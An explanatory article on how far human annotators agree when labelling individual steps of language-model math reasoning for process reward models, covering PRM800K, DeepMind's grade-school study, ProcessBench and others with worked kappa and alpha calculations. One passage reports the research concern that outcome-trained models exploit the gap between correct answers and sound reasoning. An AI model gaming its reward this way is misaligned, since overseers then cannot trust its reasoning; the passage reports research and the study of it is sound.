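# Disagreement among annotators who label individual reasoning steps

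## How reasoning steps are labelled and why the labels matter

Step labelling collects human feedback on the reasoning of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A model writes out a solution to a problem, and people known as annotators or labellers judge each line rather than only the final answer. Developers then train a second model on these judgments to score new solutions automatically. Most of this work concerns mathematics. Annotators sometimes disagree about a line, and developers have to decide how to handle these disagreements.

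A trace is the full reasoning that a model writes for one problem. A step is one segment of the trace, usually a line or a paragraph, and a step label is an annotator's judgment of that step. A process reward model learns from step labels to score each step of new traces, whereas an outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right.

### From a written solution to a trained model

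*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, OpenAI's public dataset of human step labels. In one entry, a version of GPT-4 tried to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000 in sixteen steps. In the first step, it stated the aim of finding the largest positive integer that divides both numbers. In the second, it proposed factoring both into primes and looking for the common ones. In the third, it wrongly claimed that 200,000 equals 2⁵ · 10⁴, which is 320,000. The error carried through to the final answer, which was 320,000 instead of 40,000.

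The labeller gave the first two steps a 0 (neutral) and the third a −1 (negative). The labeller also rated four alternative versions of the third step and then stopped, after a little over four and a half minutes. Nobody labelled the other thirteen steps.

Traces are split into steps mechanically. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes splitting at blank lines. The resulting steps are not always units of thought. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), a DeepMind study of grade-school problems, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues show a trace that they would accept but that an annotator marked wrong, identifying an empty line before the final answer as the incorrect step.

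During training, the process reward model reads a trace up to the end of a step and learns to predict the label that a person gave there. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \text{ is correct})$$

A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60. If the model lowers one of those steps to 0.50, the score drops to about 0.32, and another solution probably ranks higher. So if labellers tend to reject a certain kind of step, every solution that contains one ranks lower, including solutions that no person has looked at. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2 percent of their held-out test problems right by picking the top-scoring solution from as many as 1,860 candidates per problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per question, the process reward model reached 72.9 percent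 and an outcome reward model 63.8 percent. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is not clean, but the process reward model also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

Human labels are expensive, and many later datasets use automatic ones. One common method has a model finish the solution eight times from a given step and labels the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reward models trained on such labels were much worse at locating the wrong step than one trained on human labels. Another method has a language model label the steps directly. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step labelling to fields such as law and biology, gave a Llama model the correct answer and label definitions that follow Lightman and colleagues' scheme. The researchers agreed with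 the labeller on 83 percent of the traces it marked as fully correct. Without the definitions and the answer, the rate fell to 7 percent. Because both were removed at once, the drop cannot be attributed to the definitions alone, but it suggests that what a labeller knows and is told matters a great deal.

### True steps and good steps

The first step of the greatest-common-factor solution only restates the question, so it is true but unnecessary. A correctness label records whether a step is true and follows from what came before, and this step passes. It does poorly on acceptability, which is whether a step is good enough as reasoning, meaning justified, relevant, checkable or useful.

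Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*. They call a step valid if it contains no mistake in calculation or logic, and redundant if it is valid but does not help solve the problem. They trained evaluators on PRM800K and tested how well these could detect each flaw, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best evaluator scored 92.8 on invalid steps, while none scored above 72.2 on redundant ones. The two test sets came from different sources, so the gap is only weak evidence that redundancy is harder to detect. Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to the "inherent ambiguity" of redundancy, which is plausible, though a shortage of good training signal would produce the same result. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) similarly criticises standard process reward models for often giving good scores to valid but unnecessary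 steps.

### PRM800K in detail

OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics. Before training, the researchers dropped labels used for quality control and labels from tasks that a labeller could not complete. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

In PRM800K, a step is neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that a reader can verify easily. It is positive if it meets all those conditions and also moves towards the solution. Every other step is negative. A true step can therefore be negative, although people usually describe PRM800K as a set of correctness labels. For the main phase, OpenAI named the labels Great, Okay and Bad, and told labellers that a statement should take them no more than about thirty seconds to verify.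 If they felt they needed pencil and paper, the step was Bad, because the model had not explained it well enough. Labellers could rate a sensible attempt Great even if it failed, as long as it was not an obvious dead end, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from such attempts. A negative label (−1) can therefore mean that a step is false or that it is poorly explained, and a reward model trained on these labels cannot separate the two.

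Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two different ways. In the body of their paper, they write that neutral indicates ambiguity, as when a step is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is technically valid. They kept the label partly so that they could decide later whether to count such steps as positive or negative. In the appendix, neutral means correct, easy to check and unhelpful. Later researchers have adopted one description or the other. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, treats neutral as the label annotators use when they are uncertain about borderline cases, while Xia and colleagues treat it as "correct but makes no progress". The appendix is closer to what labellers worked from, and it better fits the two neutral labels in the greatest-common-factor entry. Anyone who uses the number of neutral labels to measure how often labellers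 were in doubt is probably counting many harmless restatements.

Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution. They worried that a model solution would bias labellers towards one path, and thought that the answer alone could help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a reference solution and asked them only to mark the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake meant a step with incorrect information, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Under this first-error label, every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. An early trial at DeepMind lends some support to the worry about bias. When the researchers asked annotators to write a corrected version of the wrong step, some stayed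 too close to the reference even where the model was following a different, valid approach. Judging steps may be less vulnerable to this bias than writing them, though.

OpenAI gathered the labels in two phases. Phase 1 produced about 5 percent of the final data. At each step, labellers judged several alternative continuations and could write their own if all were bad. The work was slow, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelling stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the current reward model. In phase 2, 13.2 percent of solutions ended in the right answer, compared with 85.1 percent in phase 1.

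Both choices affect what this dataset can show about disagreement. Phase 2 labellers could see the correct answer, so they usually knew from the start that the trace contained a mistake. That may well make people quicker to find fault, although Lightman and colleagues did not test for it. Labelling also stops at the first step a labeller marks negative. If one labeller rejects step 3 and a colleague accepts it, only the colleague goes on to step 4, so their labels cannot be compared beyond step 3.

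For quality control, researchers went through a set of solutions and marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, which became the gold labels. Each candidate for phase 2 judged thirty such questions, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with the gold labels at least 75 percent of the time. Phase 2 ran in ten rounds, each with 10 to 20 more check problems mixed in at random. The researchers removed labellers whose quality fell too far and used the results to write teaching material on common mistakes.

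All of this measures agreement between labellers and researchers, which is only weak evidence of agreement among labellers. Two labellers who each match the gold labels on 75 percent of items could disagree with each other on as many as half, if they err on different ones. As the paper describes it, the check also covers only which steps are incorrect, so it doesn't test whether labellers agree on which steps are positive and which are neutral. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's documentation for the data reports how often two labellers agreed. Someone could calculate a partial figure, since each record carries an anonymous labeller code and every labeller judged the same thirty screening questions, but it would cover only questions that researchers had picked by hand. *VersaPRM* puts the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80 percent, but the support for that figure is a GitHub discussion thread,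 which is weak evidence. Accuracy also differs from agreement, since two labellers can agree and both be wrong.

### Endorsed by which humans

Lightman and colleagues recommend process supervision, which trains models on step labels, for safety as well as performance. They argue that it makes interpretable reasoning more likely because it encourages models to follow "a process endorsed by humans". Training on outcomes uses the final answer as a stand-in for good behaviour, and in the worst case a model learns to exploit the difference between the two. Uesato and colleagues add that annotators have to understand a step to approve it, so process supervision selects for steps that people understand. They also caution that the written trace may not match the computation inside the model, so annotators are endorsing only the text.

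Even in grade-school arithmetic, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One of Uesato and colleagues' models, trained only on final answers, correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". Of this model's correct answers, 12.4 percent rested on at least one faulty step, compared with 3.8 percent for a model trained on step labels. These figures are averages over two raters. If a trace counts as faulty only when both raters reject it, the rates are 2.1 percent for the first model and 0.5 percent for the second. If one rejection is enough, they are 22.8 and 7.1 percent. The step-trained model has the lower rate under either rule, but each model's rate changes more than tenfold depending on how disagreement is treated.

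It matters whose judgment the labels reflect. OpenAI kept the labellers who matched its researchers. DeepMind admitted 21 of 91 candidates, based on how well their answers matched mistakes that three of the paper's authors had picked unanimously. In both projects, the labels largely reflect the judgment of a few researchers, applied by people who passed a test of agreement with them. This hardly matters for the claim that 2⁵ · 10⁴ is 200,000, because any competent person would reject it. It matters more when the label depends on whether a step is useful or sufficiently explained. Much then depends on why two annotators differ, which the data don't show, since a PRM800K record gives only a −1, a 0 or a +1, without a reason.

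Noise is disagreement caused by a mistake that the annotator would retract. Lightman and colleagues print a puzzle in which Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the chance that the bags end up the same. One step in the solution gives the number of ways this can happen as five. The correct number is ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of whichever colour Alice gave him. The step reads smoothly, and the reward model passed it. A hurried labeller might pass it too, but would surely retract the label once somebody pointed out the second ball.

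Researchers can simulate label noise by flipping labels at random. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that, when labels in PRM800K were flipped this way, a reward model that outputs a score directly was highly sensitive to the flips, while one that writes out its judgment was robust to them. Random flips are a fair model of careless labelling but a poor model of disagreement that is concentrated on particular steps.

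Some disagreement comes from ambiguity, where the step or the instruction allows more than one reading. In an example OpenAI gave its labellers, a model working on a problem about n! writes that n! = 1 · 2 · … · n. A labeller could call this step Great, because recalling the definition is the first move towards a solution, or Okay, because it only states something everyone knows. OpenAI told labellers to use their own judgment in such cases and not to worry about being fully systematic, so two careful people could follow the instructions and still choose different labels.

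A conflict of standards, also called a value conflict, occurs when competent annotators read the step and the instruction the same way but demand different things of good reasoning. In another solution from Lightman and colleagues' appendix, the model needs a number whose square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 23. It tries 3, which fails, then 5, which works because 25 is 23 plus 2. Suppose two annotators both see that this is true, and both take "reasonable" to mean something a capable solver would do. One coaches students for competitions and approves of a quick trial that anyone can check. The other teaches number theory and wants a method that would still work if 23 were replaced by a forty-digit number. Neither has made a mistake that a second look would correct. OpenAI could settle the matter by rewriting the instruction, but it would have to choose one of the two standards.

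## How agreement on step labels is measured

Researchers measure agreement by having two or more people label the same items independently and comparing the labels. In DeepMind's grade-school math study, Uesato and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed 92 percent of the time on one task and 87 percent on another. After correction for chance agreement, the scores were .915 and .34. This much wider gap comes partly from the annotators and partly from how the correction is calculated.

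### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the percentage of items that both annotators gave the same label. For example, if two annotators each give one of PRM800K's three labels to the same 100 steps, their percent agreement is the number of steps they labeled the same.

| | Tom: positive | Tom: neutral | Tom: negative | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: positive** | 48 | 10 | 2 | 60 |
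| **Ana: neutral** | 10 | 13 | 2 | 25 |
| **Ana: negative** | 2 | 2 | 11 | 15 |
| **Tom's total** | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

They match on 48 + 13 + 11 = 72 steps, so their percent agreement is 72. Some of those matches would have happened even if both had labelled at random. Artstein and Poesio (2008) survey ways to correct for this in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. They point out that two people who choose at random between two labels match on half of the items, and with three labels on only a third. Chance agreement also depends on how common each label is. If 95 percent of items belong under one of two labels, two people who guess in those proportions match 90.5 percent of the time, so an observed agreement of 90 percent would be worse than chance.

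Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reached:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept his or her own proportions of each label. Ana and Tom would then both say "positive" on 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the steps. Adding the corresponding products for the other labels gives $A_e$ = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445. Kappa is (0.72 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445), or about .50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

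Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Ana and Tom's observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.28. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn without replacement from all 200 of their labels differ, which is 0.558. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.28/0.558, again about .50. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people sort ten items into two classes and agree on six, but alpha is only .095.

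Kappa and alpha differ when one annotator is stricter than the other. Suppose Ana rejects 30 steps out of 100 and Tom rejects 10, all of them among Ana's 30. They agree on 80 steps, kappa is .41 and alpha is .38. Kappa is higher because its estimate of chance agreement accounts for Ana's higher rejection rate, so some of the disagreement counts as expected. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled measure such as alpha when researchers double-label a small sample to judge a large dataset that mostly has one label per item, which is the usual design for step labels. The question then is how closely other annotators' labels would match. Artstein and Poesio add that the two measures seldom differ much in practice.

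Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. In the table, Ana and Tom gave opposite labels, one positive and one negative, to 4 steps, and their other 24 disagreements involved the neutral label. If a researcher scores the labels as 1, 0 and −1 and weights each disagreement by the squared difference, a pair of opposite labels counts four times as much as a disagreement involving neutral, and alpha rises from .50 to .64. Any such weighting needs a justification, because different weightings give different values for the same data. Evenly spaced scores are doubtful for PRM800K, since a negative label does not always mean that a step is false.

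Unlike Cohen's original kappa, alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It leaves out steps that only one person labelled, because there is no second label to compare. This is convenient but can mislead. OpenAI's phase 2 labellers stopped at the first negative step, so alpha for their labels would leave out the later part of every trace in which someone marked a step negative.

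### Two figures from grade-school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues had two annotators judge the same solutions for 20 percent of their training problems. On the first-error label they agreed 92 percent of the time, with a kappa of .915. Rearranging the formula for kappa recovers the chance agreement behind these figures:

$$A_e = \frac{A_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

Chance agreement comes to about 6 percent, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anything up to about 12 percent. The traces averaged a little over six steps, so two people guessing which step contained the first error would seldom pick the same one. Because chance agreement is so low, kappa is close to the raw agreement.

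For evaluation, the researchers took traces with a correct final answer, 200 for each of ten models, and again used two annotators. The question was now whether the whole trace was correct. Agreement was 87 percent and kappa was .34. The same rearrangement gives (0.87 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), so chance agreement was about 80 percent. To get from there to what the annotators did, suppose that both flagged traces as faulty at the same rate $p$. Chance agreement is then $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.80 when $p$ is about 11 percent. They disagreed on 13 percent of traces, so each must have flagged 6.5 percent alone, which leaves about 4.6 percent that both flagged. For every 1,000 traces, that makes:

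| | B: faulty | B: correct | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: faulty** | 46 | 65 | 111 |
| **A: correct** | 65 | 824 | 889 |
| **B's total** | 111 | 889 | 1,000 |

This table is reconstructed from rounded figures because Uesato and colleagues did not publish the counts. Given the rounding, the share of traces that both annotators flagged could be anywhere from about 4.2 to 4.9 percent. The assumption that they flagged traces at equal rates has little effect on this share. If one flagged 5 percent of traces and the other 16 percent, the published figures would still fit, with about 4 percent flagged by both. The researchers also report trace error rates for the ten models, which allow a rougher check. Averaged, these rates imply that each annotator flagged about 8 percent of traces and that both flagged a little over 2 percent, which is lower than in the reconstruction. The paper does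 not explain the difference. In both the reconstruction and the rougher check, when one annotator flagged a trace, the other flagged it less than half the time.

In 824 of the 870 agreements in the table, neither annotator found anything wrong with the trace. If one annotator flagged 11 percent of traces and another approved every trace without reading it, they would agree on 89 percent, which is more than the real annotators did, but their kappa would be 0. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa because careless labelling can also produce high agreement when one label is very common, so the test of reliability is whether annotators agree on the rare label. They also show that kappa for a rare label is roughly the chance that when one annotator uses it, the other does too. Here that is 46 out of 111, or 41 percent, and a small correction lowers it to .34. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language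 Inference Dataset* (2020), a study of how sentences follow from one another, reports a more extreme case. Two annotators agreed 98.99 percent of the time on whether a certain tag applied, but kappa was nearly zero because both hardly ever used the tag.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on the evaluation set to the kind of error involved. Traces with a wrong final answer often contain a fairly clear-cut mistake, whereas it can be harder to judge whether a step is wrong when the final answer is right. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Annotators who agree on the position of the first error also agree on whether there is one, so on the training problems they must have agreed on whether a trace contained an error at least 92 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when the answer was right. But a trace with a wrong answer must contain an error, and the annotators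 had a reference solution, so agreement that those traces contained an error was close to automatic.

The researchers also caution that the 92 percent figure is slightly too high, because they measured it on the same duplicated problems they had used to remove annotators with low agreement. They expect the effect to be small, since most annotators' agreement rates were either clearly high or clearly low. That is a fair reason to think few annotators were kept by luck, but the figure still excludes the annotators who were removed.

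A kappa of .34 can arise without subtler errors. Two annotators who each misjudge 7 percent of traces, independently of each other and of what the trace contains, agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 87 percent of the time (0.93² + 0.07²). With the same annotators and errors of the same difficulty, kappa is .74 if half of the traces are faulty but .35 if only 5 percent are, close to the .34 that Uesato and colleagues found. The researchers' explanation is plausible on its face, but the low kappa is weak evidence for it.

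### One trace, three results

Researchers can score agreement between two annotators in several ways when each marks only the first error in a trace. Suppose one annotator puts the first error in a ten-step trace at step 4 and the other puts it at step 7.

| What the researcher compares | Items | Matches | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the trace contains an error | 1 | 1 | 100 |
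| Position of the first error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Derived label for each step | 10 | 7 | 70 |

The derived labels follow the rule Uesato and colleagues used, which counts every step from the first error onwards as incorrect. The two annotators' labels therefore match on steps 1 to 3 (correct) and steps 7 to 10 (incorrect), and differ only on steps 4 to 6. Much of this agreement comes from the rule, which adds three matches on steps 8 to 10 even though neither annotator had to look at them. The rule turned 1,560 annotated solutions in DeepMind's training data into 9,856 step labels, so an agreement rate over the step labels can give the impression that people made far more independent judgments than they did.

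The 70 percent is still meaningful because it gives partial credit for near misses and is closer to what the reward model trains on, which is the derived labels. If the second annotator had found no error, the derived labels would match on only 3 of the 10 steps. But the relevant figure is 0 for a teacher who wants to show a student where the reasoning first failed.

When annotators judge every step separately, they can agree on far fewer whole traces than individual steps. If two people agree on 95 percent of steps and their disagreements fall at random, a ten-step trace has only about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no disputed step. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of reasoning that combines several facts, two annotators agreed on at least 95.0 percent of items for every yes-or-no question they answered directly, including whether each step was sound.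 Yet they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 595 responses, or 22.9 percent of the total. Reporting only one of these figures could mislead readers about how much the annotators disagreed.

Labels for steps from the same trace tend to be correlated, because a misreading of the problem early on affects the verdict on every step that depends on it. Treating ten such steps as ten independent pieces of evidence therefore overstates the precision of the agreement score. To avoid this, *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* estimates the uncertainty in its agreement scores by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping all the responses, steps and paired labels for each question together.

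### Why figures from different datasets cannot be ranked

The choice of labels changes measured agreement even when the annotators' judgments stay the same. Ana and Tom agreed on 72 percent of steps with three labels. Merging neutral with positive, so that each step is either negative or not, raises their agreement to 92 percent, with a kappa of .69. Merging neutral with negative instead gives 76 percent agreement and a kappa of .50. PRM800K's labels allow either merger. A dataset with two labels and 92 percent agreement may therefore rest on the same judgments as one with three labels and 72 percent.

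The share of faulty traces matters as much, and it depends on how researchers choose what to label. A far smaller share of solutions ended in the right answer in OpenAI's phase 2 than in phase 1, so the same labellers, working equally carefully, could have had a very different kappa in each phase. *MathDebugger* (2025), a dataset for detecting errors in synthetic mathematics problems, reports kappas of at least .87 on simple items and at least .72 on challenging ones for judgments of whether a question or answer is correct. These are far higher than DeepMind's .34, but 30.5 percent of the dataset's answers are incorrect, and its annotators judged whole answers rather than steps. If the two imaginary annotators who each misjudge 7 percent of items moved from a set with 5 percent faulty items to one with 30.5 percent, their kappa would rise from .35 to .71.

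Percent agreement can rank two tasks in the opposite order from kappa or alpha. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, when both annotators had called a step unsound, they also chose a reason from a list. They agreed on the reason for 82.0 percent of these 910 steps, with an alpha of .754. At least one of the yes-or-no questions had higher raw agreement, at least 95.0 percent, but a lower alpha, .726. The 82.0 percent excludes every step on which the annotators disagreed about soundness.

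DeepMind's two kappa figures differ in all of these respects. The .915 measures agreement on the position of an error, which has many possible answers, while the .34 measures agreement on a two-way verdict about the whole trace. The .915 also comes from training problems that the model tended to get wrong, whereas every trace evaluated for the .34 had the right answer. The fall in kappa therefore does not show how much harder it is to judge reasoning behind a correct answer. A fair test would require having the same annotators answer the same question about both kinds of trace and publishing the full table of paired labels.

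Fixed thresholds don't settle whether agreement is high enough. A convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, treats values above .8 as good reliability and values between .67 and .8 as enough for tentative conclusions. A looser scale common in medicine counts .34 as "fair". Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". They also cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement scores were poor predictors of how well a model could learn from the labels. Models tolerated a good deal of random disagreement but did worse when the disagreement was systematic. An annotator who makes occasional random errors may therefore harm a process reward model less than one who always rejects the same kind of step, even if both have the same kappa with their colleagues.

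## Agreement on whether a mathematical step is correct

Competent people can usually settle whether a mathematical step is true, so annotators should agree often on correctness labels in mathematics. Some of the most detailed figures on this come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems released by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Each solution has a first-error label on which three experts agreed. The team built the set to test how well AI models find mistakes, but it also published how many experts it took to reach agreement.

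### How ProcessBench reached its labels

The problems come from four existing test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (problems up to Olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The team chose 200 solutions with right final answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for every other set. It had a language model redraw the step boundaries to make the steps more even.

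Every annotator had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. Their task was to find the earliest step with an error or report that there was none. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification. Beyond these criteria, the team encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise.

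In one example, a model has to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. It correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. It then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and the experts marked that step as an error. Other cases were harder, and annotators told the team they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, even though they only had to check someone else's solution. The team therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers but still told them to check every step.

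Three experts labeled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth, stopping as soon as three agreed. The team discarded the roughly 30 percent of solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed, for example when two chose step 3, two chose step 5 and one found no error. It also discarded the under 1 percent of solutions that the experts had labeled correct even though the final answer did not match the reference answer. In those cases, either the reference answer was wrong or at least three experts had missed the error.

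The table shows how often the first three experts all agreed on the solutions that the team kept. A solution is flawed if the experts settled on an error and correct if they decided there was none.

| Source of problems | Flawed solutions | First three agreed | Correct solutions | First three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 66.7% | 193 | 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 59.4% | 406 | 91.9% |
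| OlympiadBench | 661 | 52.8% | 339 | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 47.8% | 241 | 80.1% |

Annotators' agreement is 19 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K for flawed solutions and 16 points lower for correct ones. Within each dataset, agreement is about 30 points lower on flawed solutions than on correct ones.

Part of that 30-point gap comes from the task itself. Three experts who think a solution is correct can give only one answer, but three who think it is flawed must also name the same step to agree, and the flawed solutions average between five and nine steps. If all three see that a solution fails, but each has a one in ten chance of blaming a neighbouring step, they will all name the right step only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³).

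### Agreement with the discarded solutions included

Zheng and colleagues' percentages cover only the solutions they kept. An estimate for everything the experts annotated needs two steps. Weighting each percentage in the table by its number of solutions gives about 2,242 solutions on which the first three experts agreed, or 66 percent of the 3,400. That is 54 percent of the flawed solutions and 88 percent of the correct ones. The kept solutions were about 70 percent of everything annotated, and the first three experts could not have agreed on the discarded ones, apart from a few of those with a wrong final answer. The overall share is therefore:

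$$0.66 \times 0.70 \approx 0.46$$

Of every 100 solutions the experts annotated, about 46 had three matching answers after three votes, 13 more did after a fourth vote, and 11 more did after a fifth. The remaining 30 never got three matching answers.

These numbers also imply that two experts picked at random from the first three gave the same answer between 51 and 64 percent of the time. When a fourth vote settled a solution, the first three must have split two to one, so one of the three possible pairs agreed. When a solution needed a fifth vote or failed altogether, the first three either split the same way or all gave different answers. The low end of the range assumes that they all gave different answers in these cases, and the high end assumes that they split two to one.

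Most of the discarded solutions were probably flawed, because votes can scatter across several steps only when annotators think there is an error. If so, the 54 percent figure for flawed solutions overstates how often experts agree by more than the 88 percent figure for correct solutions does.

### Finding an error and locating it

Zheng and colleagues do not report how often experts agreed that a solution was flawed but named different steps. In a pilot reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators independently marked the first false step in 18 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI models. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4 percent of the time on the exact step. Counting a neighbouring step as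 a match raises the second figure to 64.3 percent, so more than a third of the mismatches were between neighbouring steps.

The pilot covered only 18 solutions and took place before the researchers had settled all their rules. The largest source of disagreement in discussion was how to treat exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 solutions, while two AI models, working separately from the physicists, labelled all 237 through a debate. For solutions labelled by both groups, the labels matched on whether there was an error 79.3 percent of the time. When both groups identified a step as wrong, they chose the same step 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent for random guessing. This comparison is between people and machines, so it is weak evidence about agreement among people, but locating the error was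 again harder than deciding whether there was one.

Location matters for training a process reward model, because two annotators who mark different first errors also disagree on the derived labels in between.

### Tasks with explicit rules

Annotators without special expertise can agree almost perfectly when the task requires little judgment. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple reasoning tasks. For one task, balancing brackets, the researchers labelled the traces mostly by computer. For the other four, at least three people read each trace, marked each step as correct or incorrect, and stopped at the first incorrect one. The researchers took the majority label and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

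| Task | Average steps per trace | Traces with a mistake, out of 300 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 11.7 | 266 | .979 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 5.4 | 260 | .998 |
| Working out an order from clues | 8.3 | 294 | .996 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 238 | .984 |

In one trace, the model has to sort the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step lists "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", omitting "hypochlorite". Anyone can identify this mistake by comparing the step with the original list, without a theory of good reasoning.

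Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. The alphas therefore show how high agreement can be when tasks leave little room for judgement. They don't reliably indicate how much annotators would agree on ordinary mathematics.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, had people label reasoning about logic puzzles. The researchers altered well-known puzzles so that the familiar answer no longer worked, and then collected 50 reasoning chains from five open models. Each sentence counted as a step. Three evaluators sorted every step into one of five categories:

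- a sound step, where a correct conclusion follows from a correct premise
- a deductive failure, where the premise is right but the conclusion is wrong
- a compounded failure, where both are wrong
- fortuitous correctness, where a wrong premise happens to lead to a right conclusion
- a declarative statement, which only repeats a clue or an earlier finding

The three pairs of evaluators agreed 90, 93 and 89 percent of the time, an average of 90.7 percent. The researchers do not correct this for chance or specify whether evaluators also had to match on the finer error codes within each category. They do report roughly how common each category was among the models' steps, with sound steps at about half and restatements at just under a fifth. If the evaluators used the categories in similar proportions, chance agreement would be about a third and kappa around .86, which is high for a choice among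 five categories. The guidelines also told evaluators to mark an error when they were unsure, which gave them a shared default and may have raised agreement.

### Olympiad proofs

Proofs are harder to label because the annotator has to check whether each step has enough support, and there is often no final answer to compare with. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent Olympiad-level problems. Annotators labelled all 1,860 steps, including those after the first error, and counted any step that relied on an earlier mistake as incorrect. They marked 58 percent as correct.

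The work took more than 500 hours. The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, worked through Turing, a company that supplies data for AI development. They had the official solutions and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours. Each solution then went through three rounds of review to resolve disagreements.

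Pandit and colleagues do not publish how often the reviewers disagreed with the first annotator or how many labels changed, but the hours they report give some idea of how the reviews worked. They put average review time at 63 minutes per solution. Adding the 90 minutes of grading and multiplying by 200 solutions gives 510 hours, close to the reported total, so the 63 minutes probably covered all three reviews, at about 21 minutes each. A reviewer who spends 21 minutes on a proof that took 90 minutes to grade is probably checking the existing labels rather than starting again. Such a reviewer can catch clear mistakes, but may leave a doubtful label alone because a colleague has already given a reason for it. The final labels therefore do not measure how much the annotators would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

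### When annotators start from a machine's labels

Two datasets from 2026 report agreement between annotators who saw machine suggestions. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about medical cases, pairs of physicians independently reviewed the same 1,000 cases. Each physician saw the original reasoning, a version with errors added and the system's proposed labels for the faulty steps. Cohen's kappa was .691 for whether each step contained an error. But accepting the system's labels counted as giving those labels, so two physicians who accepted all of them would agree perfectly. The physicians would probably have agreed less if they had labelled the steps without suggestions.

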